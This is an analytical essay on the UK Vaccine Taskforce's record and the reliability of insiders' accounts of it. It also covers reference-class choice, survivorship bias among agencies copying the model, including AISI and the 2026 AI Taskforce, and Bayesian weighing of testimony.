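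Two reviews came from people with less of a stake. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which reports to the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, credited the taskforce's success to "expertise and agility" at the end of November 2020. Its reviewers had not worked for Bingham, but Pfizer had announced its trial results three weeks earlier, so they knew that the gamble had paid off. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, began an investigation in August 2020. Bingham objected to the timing, and in January 2021 she wrote to the NAO's head that the audit was badly conceived and carried out. When she raised the subject at the hearing, counsel stopped her, citing parliamentary privilege, and nobody there tested whether she or the auditors were right.

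### Who built it

The press release says Vallance is best known for leading the Vaccine Taskforce, "delivering the UK's vaccination programme". The department that inherited the taskforce's records described a smaller role to the Inquiry. *Opening Statement on Behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* says that Vallance saw the need for a dedicated unit, won support for it across government and chaired its first board of outside experts. After Bingham was appointed in early May 2020, Vallance advised on specific matters when asked. The health department ran the vaccination programme throughout, separately from the taskforce.

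Vallance was a minister in DSIT when its lawyers made this submission, so the department had every reason to give him as much credit as possible. Its claim that he was in charge only briefly is therefore more believable, although that account also made other people responsible for what happened after May. The Inquiry took written evidence from Vallance for these hearings but did not call him to be questioned.

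DSIT also says that Alexandra Jones, the civil servant who first led the team, appointed the initial taskforce, and names Bingham, the manufacturing expert Ian McCubbin and the director general Nick Elliott among the key appointments. Bingham, by contrast, believes Boris Johnson, then prime minister, largely made the decision to appoint her. She says the cabinet secretary chose Elliott and she invited McCubbin on to the steering group herself. Part of the difference is over which step counts as the appointment, since Jones did ask Bingham to join the earlier expert board. But it resembles the overclaiming Ross and Sicoly found in married couples.

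The accounts differ more seriously about what Bingham inherited. She describes officials who knew little about the pharmaceutical industry and had asked a management consultancy with no vaccine expertise to survey the world's vaccines. DSIT describes a unit that already had the head of the regulator among its advisers and was building relationships with Moderna and Pfizer, after the Oxford–AstraZeneca deal had been agreed. Both descriptions could be accurate, because they cover different facts about the same few weeks.

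Conway and Ross's students remembered their old skills as worse than they had been, which is a reason not to rely on the new leader's description alone. That description can be checked against the evidence of the team's previous leader in *Vaccine Taskforce* (Jones, 2025), although she too was writing for the department whose work was being examined.

### Under questioning

Bingham's sworn evidence is more useful than the press release for judging how much power the taskforce had. Before taking the job she set conditions, including a direct line to the Prime Minister, quick decisions, a dedicated budget and the right to approve all communications, and her letter of appointment largely granted them. But she told the Inquiry that the steering group "did not have spending authority" and only made recommendations. Four ministers, from the business and health departments, the Treasury and the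 Cabinet Office, approved the large deals. The press offices of the business department and Number 10 had to clear each of her interviews, and often took so long that the chance had passed. The Cabinet Office blocked the advertising for a national register of trial volunteers after the taskforce had won approval for the cost in its business case.

An email from July 2020 supports Bingham's account of a slow start. In it she complained to Cat Little, a senior Treasury official, that the taskforce had received no money "even for day-to-day working". She said she had told Johnson that the government was the biggest risk to the taskforce, and that he was shocked. Little replied that no Treasury decision had held the taskforce up and that most approvals had taken a day or two. The exchange shows that Bingham was frustrated at the time and did not invent this for her book, but it does not settle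 who was right about the delay. The date of the main approval is also uncertain, since Bingham gives 11 September and the government's review gives July.

Insiders praise the ministerial panel more than any other part of the design. Bingham called it "fantastic", and DSIT says it made decisions much faster. According to counsel, the panel started work on about 27 August. By then the taskforce had reached outline agreements for at least six of its seven vaccines, including the two the UK used first. The panel may have sped up the binding contracts that followed, but it cannot be the reason Britain got an early place in the queue.

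The direct line to the Prime Minister is harder to judge. In her statement, Bingham says that she did not have "a great deal of interaction" with Johnson. In person, she said that reporting to him was "worth its weight in gold" because it kept ministers and officials in two rival departments from interfering. Both can be true if the line worked mainly as a deterrent, and she seldom had to go to him because her colleagues knew she could. Only Bingham was in a position to notice this effect, and documents are unlikely to record interference that did not happen. The government's review credits the top of government for a different reason, that officials briefed the Prime Minister every week. It does not say when those meetings began, and they also covered the vaccination campaign, so they may have taken place mostly after Bingham left.

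Counsel's questions shaped some of her answers. After she called her conversations with Number 10 "not very regular", he asked whether Johnson had frequently "banged the drum" for speed. She asked him to repeat the question and then agreed. Historians should give more weight to her own description than to her agreement with counsel's.

Questioning also revealed a dispute that a reader of the written statement alone would not have learned about. The statement says there was no tension between the business and health departments over whether the taskforce should also handle drugs for people already ill with Covid-19. In the hearing, she said there had been "open warfare" between the two departments when she arrived, and that this was one reason to leave the drugs out. Perhaps she meant in the statement that her decision had ended the dispute.

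Her view of civil servants also changed with the setting. In her written statement, she complained that officials and ministers had almost no scientific, industrial or commercial skills and were obsessed with procedure. Asked in person about contracts, project management and diplomacy, she said that the civil servants on her team "did really well", and she agreed that the taskforce's success was not due to outsiders running it. These answers deserve more weight than her criticisms because they go against the main argument of her book. She added that her chief negotiator, Madelaine McTernan, and her programme director, Todd, had both had careers in the private sector. The evidence fits the idea that the taskforce worked because it used people who had done similar jobs before, wherever they came from.

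### The antibodies

Bingham readily admitted one failure, answering "No" when asked whether she had succeeded on antibodies. People with weak immune systems respond poorly to vaccines, so the taskforce wanted to protect them with Evusheld, a long-acting antibody treatment from AstraZeneca. In June 2020 it provisionally agreed to buy a million doses. The company then found that it could make only 2.5 million for the whole world, and Elliott asked the health department how many doses it needed at a minimum. That December the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, advised against a large purchase because vaccines were arriving, and suggested about 50,000 doses if ministers wanted some. The government signed no contract.

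This is less of an admission than it seems, because she blames the health department. She told the Inquiry that the officials' real concern was cost. When counsel pointed out that Whitty's letter did not mention cost, she quoted Van-Tam, who had called costs "entirely rational factors" in such decisions. Van-Tam sat on her own steering group, yet she also said the taskforce strongly supported buying the drug. The insiders agree about what happened but disagree about why, and about whether it was a mistake.

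Later events do not settle the argument. The American regulator authorised Evusheld in December 2021 and withdrew the authorisation 13 months later because new variants were resistant to it. An early British order might well have protected people in between, as Bingham believes, but nobody making the decision in December 2020 could have known how long the drug would work.

### How many goals?

Among its seven reasons for the taskforce's success, DSIT lists a "single objective", which was to have a vaccine available by the end of 2020 if possible. Bingham says Johnson gave her three goals on 6 May: to secure vaccines for the UK, ensure other countries got a fair share, and prepare the UK for future pandemics. In June she turned these into seven written goals, each with a page of measurable targets. According to the government's review, her appointment letter set two objectives and asked her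 to help with a third. Carroll and colleagues count three objectives under one "moonshot".

The taskforce looks more successful if it had a single goal, which it achieved with three weeks to spare. By Bingham's count it had three goals, largely achieved the first and fell short on the others. She says the UK was not among the leading donors of vaccines per head when it mattered, whereas Carroll and colleagues call the taskforce one of the "earliest and largest donors" to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines. The review's figures are closer to her view. Among the G7 countries, the UK promised to donate 1.5 doses per person, compared with 2.7 for the United States, 2.1 for Germany and 1.8 for France.

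Insiders may sincerely remember the goal they reached as the one that mattered most. But a lesson about the value of a single goal requires some evidence that the taskforce had one, and the documents from May and June 2020 suggest it did not.

### Six causes

The Inquiry published its findings on 16 April 2026 in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Vaccines and therapeutics (Module 4) Report* (2026). Its chair, Hallett, in *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, attributes the success of the vaccines to six things:

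- decades of research around the world, including work on messenger RNA (mRNA), the technology in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines
- the UK's science and its system for running clinical trials
- existing networks of vaccine specialists
- the temporary taskforces, above all the Vaccine Taskforce
- the government's willingness to pay for vaccines that might fail
- the MHRA's new way of approving vaccines

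The insiders' lists are much narrower. Carroll and colleagues' factors and DSIT's seven reasons all describe how the taskforce itself worked, which is the part of the effort insiders saw most closely. Bingham gives more credit to people outside the taskforce. She praises June Raine, who ran the MHRA, for having her staff review trial data as it came in, and she credits nearly 40 companies, charities and universities that began planning vaccine production in February 2020, before the taskforce existed and without a contract.

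The government's review separates "causal factors", such as expertise and fast decisions, from "other factors". The other factors include drug companies' huge incentive to make a vaccine, which applied in every rich country, and the decision to invest before trials had finished, which both Bingham and DSIT treat as central to what the taskforce did.

Hallett had no unit to defend, and she heard from regulators, ministers, scientists and bereaved families as well as the taskforce, so her list of causes is better evidence than any insider's. But like the insiders, she knew the outcome. Her counsel began his questions to Bingham by saying that the programme's success was self-evident, and at the end Hallett repeated another witness's description of Bingham's appointment as a "stroke of genius". Few people doubt that the taskforce helped, and Hallett's list supports that claim, but she does not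 say how much each cause contributed.

### Britain without the taskforce

The government's review estimates that the vaccines saved 123,100 lives in England up to September 2022, and Hallett cites a study that puts the number at almost 450,000 up to March 2023. The taskforce's share is only the lives that would have been lost if the UK had bought its vaccines in some other way, and the best evidence on that is how others bought theirs. The table uses the review's signing dates.

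| Buyer | Oxford–AstraZeneca | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna | First vaccinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 17 May 2020 | 20 July | 30 November | 8 December |
| United States | 20 May | 22 July | 11 August | 14 December |
| European Union | 14 August | 11 November | 25 November | 27 December |

Britain was only two or three days ahead of the United States on the first two vaccines. The Americans had their own taskforce, Operation Warp Speed, with Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GSK, as chief adviser and an army general in charge of logistics. It too ordered several vaccines before their trials ended. The comparison suggests that the British unit's success was not a fluke, but it cannot show how a country would have done without such a unit, because both had one.

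The EU was about three months behind the UK on AstraZeneca and nearly four on Pfizer. By the end of March 2021 the UK had given a first dose to nearly half its population, and the EU to little more than a tenth. Some of that gap came from a British decision to delay second doses so that more people could have a first. Besides lacking a taskforce, the EU differed from the UK in that the European Commission was buying for 27 governments and took over the negotiations only in June. Four member states had already agreed outline terms with AstraZeneca that month, so ordinary governments could strike a deal quickly when only a few were involved.

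Ordering early had less effect on when vaccination began than on how many doses arrived in the following months. The EU signed with Pfizer 16 weeks later than the UK but started vaccinating only 19 days after the UK. The MHRA approved the vaccine 19 days before the European regulator did, which accounts for the whole delay.

The plan officials had before Bingham arrived is a more realistic alternative than joining the EU's scheme. As she recalls it, the UK was expected to back the Oxford vaccine and one from Imperial College London, and to order from Moderna. Her experts doubted that anyone could manufacture the Imperial vaccine at scale, and it was never approved. If the old plan had gone ahead without Pfizer, British vaccinations would have started with Oxford's on 4 January 2021, 27 days later than they did. But only Bingham describes the plan this way. DSIT says Vallance was already in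 touch with Pfizer in March and April, so officials might have added it anyway.

The taskforce contributed least to the Oxford vaccine. The government had supported the underlying technology since 2016 and agreed to pay for the clinical trials in March 2020. John Bell, an Oxford professor, brought the university and AstraZeneca together, and by the end of April they had agreed terms that included 100 million doses for the UK. The taskforce's help with production is better documented. It paid for equipment at Oxford Biomedica's factory, which later made the active ingredient for over 76 million doses, and it reserved a plant in Wales that put more than 87 million doses into vials.

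Pfizer's vaccine would have existed without British help, since the company turned down government money for its development. The taskforce could affect only how many doses the UK got and when. In Bingham's best story, she learned in July 2020 that the Trump administration might seize the entire supply under the Defense Production Act. Within 24 hours, Elliott and McTernan agreed terms protecting the companies against lawsuits, and the UK became the first country to sign. The dates in the table fit this, and in her email to Little that month Bingham called the Pfizer agreement the one "happy exception" to the government's slowness. But elsewhere in her statement she notes that a German company owned the rights and that the doses would come from Belgium, so the American law probably could not have applied to them. The taskforce did rush, but the danger may have been smaller than her story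 suggests.

The taskforce may have chosen badly on Moderna, which offered to make the UK the first country outside America to receive its vaccine in return for full payment in advance. Bingham's team doubted that the company could deliver before the middle of 2021 at best, so it ordered later and on a small scale. She writes that this forecast was correct "as it turned out", but it came true partly because the taskforce had acted on it. EU countries that had also signed in November 2020 received their first Moderna doses in January 2021, while the UK did not use any until April.

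Bingham also writes that, "against very high odds", all seven choices proved right. The taskforce's business case put each vaccine's chance of success at 5% to 10%. At 10% each, and assuming independent outcomes, there was a 52% chance that at least one of the seven would work and a one in ten million chance that all would. All seven eventually won British approval, which suggests that the estimates were much too low. They were based on ordinary vaccine development, without emergency money or a whole industry working on one virus. Five vaccines that the taskforce did not choose also went into use in 25 or more countries each. Its experts probably chose well, as their rejection of the Imperial vaccine suggests, but the candidates as a group were much better than anyone knew.

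Comparing the UK's vaccine and drug programmes holds the country, the government and the disease constant. In a closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a lawyer arguing on behalf of people who felt let down described the drug programme as "slower, it was more bureaucratic", with more limited results than the vaccine programme. Bingham agreed that the drugs went through a slower process. But the drugs had a taskforce too, which weakens the contrast as evidence for the Vaccine Taskforce. The drug taskforce's leaders had a vaguer remit and, in Bingham's view, a harder scientific problem. The most important treatment of the pandemic, the steroid dexamethasone, came from a large hospital trial that Bingham deliberately left alone because it was running well. By March 2021 dexamethasone had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK.

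The taskforce probably brought forward millions of doses in the first half of 2021, and may have brought forward the first vaccinations by a few weeks. That is a large achievement, because more than a thousand people a day were dying in January 2021. But most retellings greatly overstate it by crediting the taskforce with the vaccines as a whole.

### From vaccines to AI

The insiders are more cautious than the government about copying the taskforce. Carroll and colleagues recommend the model for a few specific, time-limited goals, and warn against "taskforcification", the habit of creating a taskforce for every problem. Bingham told the Inquiry that the country should not need taskforces at all. She wants a permanent body of experts, as the country has for defence, and complains that many initiatives are called "VTF-like" but lack the features that mattered. The insiders have the most to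 gain from the taskforce's reputation, so their doubts about copying it deserve more weight than their praise.

The AI Taskforce was announced with broad goals and no time limit. It will direct the government's whole AI strategy, promote economic growth and spread AI through public services. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, will move into the same office. This looks more like the Vaccine Taskforce's third goal, building lasting industrial strength, than its first. Bingham says that she did "very modestly" on the third goal. After she left, the government cancelled a contract for a vaccine to be made in Scotland, and the board of the vaccine manufacturing centre that the taskforce had helped to fund sold the centre to an American company. The government's review did not assess the long-term part of the third goal, so the official evidence of success covers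 the part of the Vaccine Taskforce's work that is least like the AI Taskforce's.

The two taskforces' reporting lines look similar on paper. The AI Taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Vallance as chair reports to the Prime Minister. But DSIT attributes much of the Vaccine Taskforce's success to having a full-time expert leader. Bingham had spent 30 years investing in drug companies and knew many of the executives she dealt with. Vallance became chair of a scheme to develop the region between Oxford and Cambridge on the same day he took the AI job. His expertise is in medicine, and DSIT told the Inquiry that he took on vaccines largely because of that background, which a chief scientific adviser shouldn't be expected to have. If expertise made the Vaccine Taskforce work, the people Vallance recruits will matter more than his experience of running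 it.

People outside the taskforce also judged the vaccines. Trials with tens of thousands of volunteers showed whether each one worked, and a regulator that did not answer to Bingham decided whether anyone could use it. Historians can therefore say with confidence that the taskforce bought good vaccines, whatever they think of the memoirs. Nobody will run a trial on whether an AI strategy has improved public services, and the main accounts of whether it did may again come from the people in charge. They could make those accounts easier to check by writing down measurable targets before they know whether they will meet them, as Bingham did in June 2020, but the announcement of the AI Taskforce contains no such targets.

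## Which past agencies belong in the comparison?

Ministers compared the AI Taskforce with the Vaccine Taskforce, but they could have chosen other units, and each would have suggested a different chance of success. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one. An insurer could class a 50-year-old marathon runner who smokes with other 50-year-olds, other smokers or other marathon runners. Each class gives a different risk of dying in the next ten years, and nothing about the runner makes one of them correct.

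Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treat it as a fault in frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a group of cases. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the other main views face the same problem, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of confidence. Someone who is 70% sure that the AI Taskforce will succeed has put it in some class, if only a vague one such as "units the Prime Minister cares about".

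The choice of agencies can greatly change the estimated success rate. At least five governments worked on an atomic bomb during the Second World War: the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. Only the United States, with British help, had one by August 1945, a success rate of one in five. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also recognises five nuclear powers, but all of them succeeded, because only countries that had tested a bomb qualified.

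AI bodies can belong to several classes of agency at once. People who want an AI Manhattan Project class it with weapons programmes. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that tests advanced models, is partly a research laboratory, and would look more like a safety regulator if it gained legal powers. Ilott and Leung preferred to call it "a cutting-edge start-up in government" in *Our First Year*. Each class suggests a different worry. Weapons programmes attract spies, laboratories can finish their research too late to affect a decision, regulators can grow too close to the companies they watch, and most start-ups fail.

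Statisticians have some partial remedies. According to a University of Kent blog post, the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 choosing between classes with Akaike's Information Criterion, a formula that rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case. A government setting up one AI unit has an individual case, and only a handful of past agencies to learn from.

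### Four technologies and one agency

Vermeer's RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer asks the same questions about each, such as how dangerous it is, how much it costs to enter the field, and whether it involves physical objects that a government can control.

The best precedent depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that inspectors can track, Vermeer thinks something like an IAEA for AI might help. If it poses little risk, governments could follow the example of the Internet, where the United States paid for the early research and then left the standards to private bodies. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, genetic engineering is a better guide, because researchers agreed on limits among themselves. Vermeer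 warns against copying American policy on encryption. Export controls did not keep strong encryption from determined users, but they probably cost American software companies sales and left security flaws that engineers were still finding in 2023.

Vermeer's method makes the choice of comparison class visible, so readers can argue with it. Vermeer concedes in a footnote that self-driving cars also fit the description that leads to an IAEA-style agency. Few people want an international agency to inspect cars, so the description must leave out something that matters, probably the scale of the possible harm.

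Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because influential people already propose them as models for AI, and partly because they differ from one another. This is a sensible way to examine those proposals, but it can't show how often governments manage new technologies well, because technologies that nobody cites as models had no chance of being chosen.

Three of Vermeer's four histories also rely on insiders for much of their evidence of success. The claim that scientists everywhere observed the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments is quoted from Paul Berg, who helped to organise the pause. The main source for the Internet's history is an account whose authors include Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, who designed its basic protocols. The account of how the National Security Agency (NSA) won academics' consent to reviews of their encryption research in 1979 comes from the NSA's own historian.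 Vermeer's evidence for the later failure of encryption policy comes mostly from a 1996 report by the National Research Council, an outside body.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a book about the IAEA, doubts that even a well-documented agency can serve as a template. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that history offers lessons but "does not provide blueprints". Governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the IAEA, and they adopted the instruments that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones. President Eisenhower, who proposed the agency in 1953, also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and turn public attention away from weapons.

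Röhrlich also answers the common objection that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was. This makes the IAEA a closer match for AI than critics of the comparison think, but a less encouraging one. Röhrlich's own comparison group is much wider, starting with the International Telegraph Union of 1865. It includes civil aviation and outer space, which AI policy writers cite less often than nuclear weapons.

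### Fame selects the agencies and the authors

Success makes governments want to copy an agency and publishers want a book by the person who ran it, such as Bingham's on the Vaccine Taskforce. Eddie Gray chaired the Antivirals Taskforce, which looked for Covid-19 drugs that people could take at home. His account is a witness statement, Gray (2025), that the Covid-19 Inquiry requested in October 2023. Inquiries ask people for evidence whether or not anyone would buy their memoirs, so it is worth looking for inquiry files.

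The two effects compound. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 agencies succeeded. If 30% of the heads of successful agencies write memoirs and 5% of the heads of failed ones do, there will be 150 memoirs of success and 25 of failure. If researchers then read half of the memoirs of success and a fifth of the memoirs of failure, they will read 75 and 5. About 94% of the memoirs they read will come from successful agencies, although only half of all agencies succeeded.

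Reading only about successes can lead people to see causes that don't exist. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from economics. Scholars trying to explain rapid growth in poor countries often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control of their workers, so many concluded that repressing labour helped economies grow.

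Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free, to 4, where governments banned or completely controlled them or violence against workers was severe. She compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries but 7% in the wider sample, where the slight trend was in the opposite direction. Plenty of slow-growing countries had repressed their workers too. Geddes doesn't claim to have disproved the theory, since a test with more variables might still support it.

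The East Asian result is a warning for anyone who studies agencies. Those scholars chose countries by region, but East Asia grew much faster than most other regions, so choosing by region was nearly the same as choosing by growth. Neutral-sounding categories such as "wartime projects" and "crisis units" can create the same problem. If people remember only the ones that worked, a researcher who studies them is unintentionally choosing by outcome.

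Jerker Denrell described the same problem in business in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Failed companies close or change course, so there is little information about what they did. In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell tells students that all successful executives brush their teeth, an example of a shared habit that doesn't explain success. Denrell thought of the problem at a seminar about people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win over sceptics, and Denrell thought people would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

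Forgetting failed agencies distorts judgments about risk-taking most. Suppose 100 cautious agencies all score 5 out of 10, while half of 100 bold agencies score 10 and half score 0. Both groups average 5. If everyone forgets the agencies that scored 0, the bold ones appear to average 10, and boldness seems to explain their success. Carroll and colleagues list a willingness to take risks among the reasons the Vaccine Taskforce did well.

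The British government also took risks to buy protective equipment for hospitals in 2020. Writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Keenan points out in *Government taskforces are not a long-term solution* that working outside normal systems with a higher tolerance for risk produced both the vaccines and the equipment scandal. The health department later wrote off £8.7 billion on equipment it had bought for £12.1 billion, though more than half of the loss came from a fall in prices. An analyst judging whether emergency freedoms work needs to consider both cases.

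A list of only successes can still answer some questions. The Radiation Laboratory, for example, is enough to show that a fast wartime project can do without Groves's secrecy rule. But researchers cannot avoid selection bias by studying one agency for its own sake. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a review of selection bias in case studies, argues that it should worry even researchers who do not care whether their findings are general.

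### Copies of the Vaccine Taskforce

A better test of the Vaccine Taskforce as a model is how well the units that copied it have done. The comparison has to exclude the Taskforce itself, because ministers copied it because it had succeeded. Since 2021 they have set up at least nine units modelled on it, and that count may well miss some that closed quietly.

Boris Johnson announced the Antivirals Taskforce on 20 April 2021, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. *Antivirals Taskforce Objectives and Deliverables* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2021), a letter from Gray to Johnson that August, restated the goal of having at least two effective new antivirals ready by the autumn, which patients could take by mouth outside hospital. In a paper for the health secretary, published by the Inquiry as Antivirals Taskforce (2025), Gray recommended buying 25 million courses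 from two companies, but the government ordered about five million. The medicines regulator approved molnupiravir on 4 November 2021 and Paxlovid on 31 December, about ten days after autumn ended.

A lawyer for Clinically Vulnerable Families, a patients' group, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the taskforce "ultimately succeeded in procuring two oral antivirals". The group was criticising the government, so its concession is better evidence than praise from Gray would be. It complained that people with weak immune systems often can't take Paxlovid because it reacts badly with their other medicines.

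The Antivirals Taskforce bought what Johnson had asked for, but one of its two purchases, molnupiravir, did much less good than he had hoped. The government's page on *The COVID-19 Antivirals and Therapeutics Taskforce* lists the PANORAMIC trial among those the taskforce supported. The trial's investigators reported in *The Lancet* that, among about 25,000 mostly vaccinated people, molnupiravir did not reduce hospital admissions or deaths, though patients recovered sooner. Hallett counts the discovery of an effective treatment among the pandemic's success stories, but probably means dexamethasone, which doctors were using ten months before the taskforce existed.

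The health missions came next. In November 2022 the government promised £113 million for research on cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction, according to NHFT Libraries' *Government to use Vaccine Taskforce model to tackle health challenges* (2022), a digest for hospital staff. New medicines usually take more than four years to reach patients, so it is too early to tell whether these four missions have worked.

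Hockley (2023), in *Mission Possible*, a paper for the London School of Economics' consulting arm, notes that the government adopted the model for these missions after dissolving the Vaccine Taskforce itself into the UK Health Security Agency. Ordinary officials then took another six months to complete a research and manufacturing agreement with Moderna that the taskforce had begun. Moderna paid for the paper, so there is reason for some caution about its choice of example, but anyone can check the dates.

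The Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, led by the investor Ian Hogarth, became AISI. Coleman and Lawrence say in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that the government modelled the taskforce on the vaccine team. According to Ilott and Leung, AISI evaluated 16 AI models in its first year, and it released Inspect, testing software that other governments and some AI companies now use. This is an insider account, since Ilott was AISI's director and Leung its chief technology officer. But Coleman and Lawrence also call AISI world-leading and say it was among the few organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos model before release. American export controls cut off its access in June 2026. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, consulted the institute before setting up a cabinet committee on AI on 30 November, Zhang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

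AISI has probably achieved more than any of the other copies. Its success also affected who wrote the history and who got the next job, since Ilott now runs the AI Taskforce.

In January 2026 the government decided to use the model more widely. In the press release *Move fast, fix things*, the minister Darren Jones promised to apply it "in 'peace time'", with faster hiring and purchasing, more risk-taking and a direct line to the top of government. Jones cited the Vaccine Taskforce and the Passport Office, which had recovered from a crisis of its own. Keenan replies that the lessons from these two are very different, because the Taskforce relied on outside experts and a high tolerance for risk, while the Passport Office relied on patient attention to detail.

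Less of the Vaccine Taskforce model survived in practice. In February a Cabinet Office minister, Baroness Anderson, said that the new taskforces would draw on existing budgets, whereas Bingham had insisted on a dedicated one. In an April answer, reprinted as Parallel Parliament's *Public Bodies* (2026), she was still describing their powers in the future tense. By 1 June, according to Parallel Parliament, the government had started two pilots, both led by departmental ministers. One shares data across the criminal justice system, and the other speeds up support services for victims of violence against women and girls. Because these pilots differ so much from the Vaccine Taskforce, their success or failure would be weak evidence about whether its model works.

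The AI Taskforce followed in July. In September Burnham announced three more taskforces, on the cost of living, public control and community renewal. The official announcement, *Prime Minister puts public control community regeneration and cost of living*, says that the cost of living taskforce will "look to address the long term issues facing families", a goal that is hard to measure. Keenan, in *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities*, describes all three as groups of officials who coordinate departments. They have little in common with the Vaccine Taskforce beyond the name. Keenan adds that "taskforce" has no formal definition in British government and brings no particular powers, and that many officials are tired of taskforces.

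| Unit | Begun | Record by December 2026 | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antivirals Taskforce | April 2021 | Bought two drugs, one of them weak and one slightly late | A patients' group that criticises the results; the trial's investigators |
| Four health missions | November 2022 | Received research money; benefit to patients unknown | The government; Hockley |
| Frontier AI Taskforce, now AISI | 2023 | Tests leading models; lost access for a time in June 2026 | Ilott and Leung, who ran it; Coleman and Lawrence |
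| Two pilots, on justice data and violence against women and girls | By June 2026 | Started work | The Cabinet Office |
| AI Taskforce | July 2026 | Too new to judge | UK government |
| Three coordinating taskforces (doubtful copies) | September 2026 | Too new to judge | Keenan |

The estimated success rate depends heavily on which of these units are included. The next table treats the Antivirals Taskforce and AISI as successes. Its last two columns show the lowest and highest rates that the unsettled cases could produce.

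| Class | Units | Successes so far | Rate if all unsettled units fail | Rate if all unsettled units succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two successes that Jones cited | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Copies with a result to judge | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Copies at least three years old | 6 | 2 | 33% | 100% |
| All nine copies | 9 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| All nine and the September taskforces | 12 | 2 | 17% | 100% |

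A stricter judge might count the Antivirals Taskforce as a failure because of molnupiravir, which would lower the minimum success rate for the nine copies from 22% to 11%. If the taskforce counts as a success and half of the seven unsettled copies eventually succeed, the rate will be about 61%. That would be a respectable record for difficult government projects, but far from the certainty that Jones's two examples suggest.

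Most of the copies are too new to have failed, and three of the nine began in 2026, so these figures do not show that the model is bad. But after five years of imitation, only two copies have a record anyone can judge, and the British government has kept adding new ones without waiting for results.

### Arguing about the outside view

Psychologists call this kind of counting the outside view. It means setting aside a new case's particular details and estimating its likely outcome from how similar cases turned out. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that people had stretched the phrase to cover much weaker reasoning, including loose analogies and a distrust of anything that sounds strange. There is good evidence for forecasting from a large set of closely similar cases, but he argued that people borrow the prestige of that method for arguments that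 don't use it. He advised them to drop the phrase and say exactly what they had done.

The objection applies to agencies because they are so easy to reclassify. An admirer of the AI Taskforce can class it with the Vaccine Taskforce and Operation Warp Speed, while a sceptic can class it with large government computer projects, many of which ran late and over budget. Both can say they are taking the outside view without explaining why their class is the right one.

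One reply is to use several classes at once, as Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe good forecasters doing in *Superforecasting* (2015). Suppose a researcher estimates the AI Taskforce's chance of success from three classes. The successes that Jones cited give 100%. The copies at least three years old give 67%, if half of the unsettled ones succeed. For units set up to coordinate departments, the researcher guesses that 30% achieve their aims. Jones cited his examples because they had succeeded, so that class should carry no weight. Leaving it out lowers the average from about 66% to about 49%.

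Using several classes of agencies limits the damage from one bad choice, and writing them down lets other people object to a particular one. Using several doesn't help if the agencies in all of them were chosen for their fame, because averaging several lists of successes still gives too high a success rate. A researcher should include at least one class whose members were chosen for a reason unrelated to how they turned out, such as every unit that a government announced in a given year.

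### Learning from one case

Some events have too few precedents to give a useful success rate. Governments have only once seriously negotiated over placing a new weapon as powerful as the atomic bomb under an international authority, and that proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, that one failure lowers the estimated chance of success for a similar plan from 50% to 33%. A single case should not change the estimate much more than that.

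Zaidi and Dafoe still find lessons in it, and they word most of them as things that can or may happen, for example that support for such radical schemes may be shallow or cynical. One case can show that something is possible, but not that it usually happens.

One case can also contain many smaller ones, such as the Manhattan Project's dozens of sites. But those sites shared a war, a general and a very large budget, so thirty of them provide much less evidence than thirty separate projects would.

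## How much should one insider's account change a researcher's mind?

A researcher can first use the record of similar agencies to estimate how likely a lesson is to be right. How far an insider's account should move that estimate depends on how many times likelier the insider is to give that account if the lesson is right than if it is wrong (the likelihood ratio). The probabilities in the examples below are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

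### A chair who credits direct access

Suppose the former chair of an agency writes that direct access to the head of government was decisive. Before opening the book, the researcher gave this claim a 30% chance of being true. If access was decisive, the researcher thinks there is a 95% chance that the chair would say so. If it was not, the researcher still puts that chance at 70%, because the meetings were memorable and access flatters the person who had it.

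Among 1,000 hypothetical chairs like this, access was decisive for 300, and 285 of them say it was. Access was not decisive for the other 700, but 490 of them say it was. So 775 chairs make the claim, and 285 of them, about 37%, are right. Odds give the same result with less arithmetic. Multiplying the starting odds of 30 to 70 by the likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, gives about 41 to 70.

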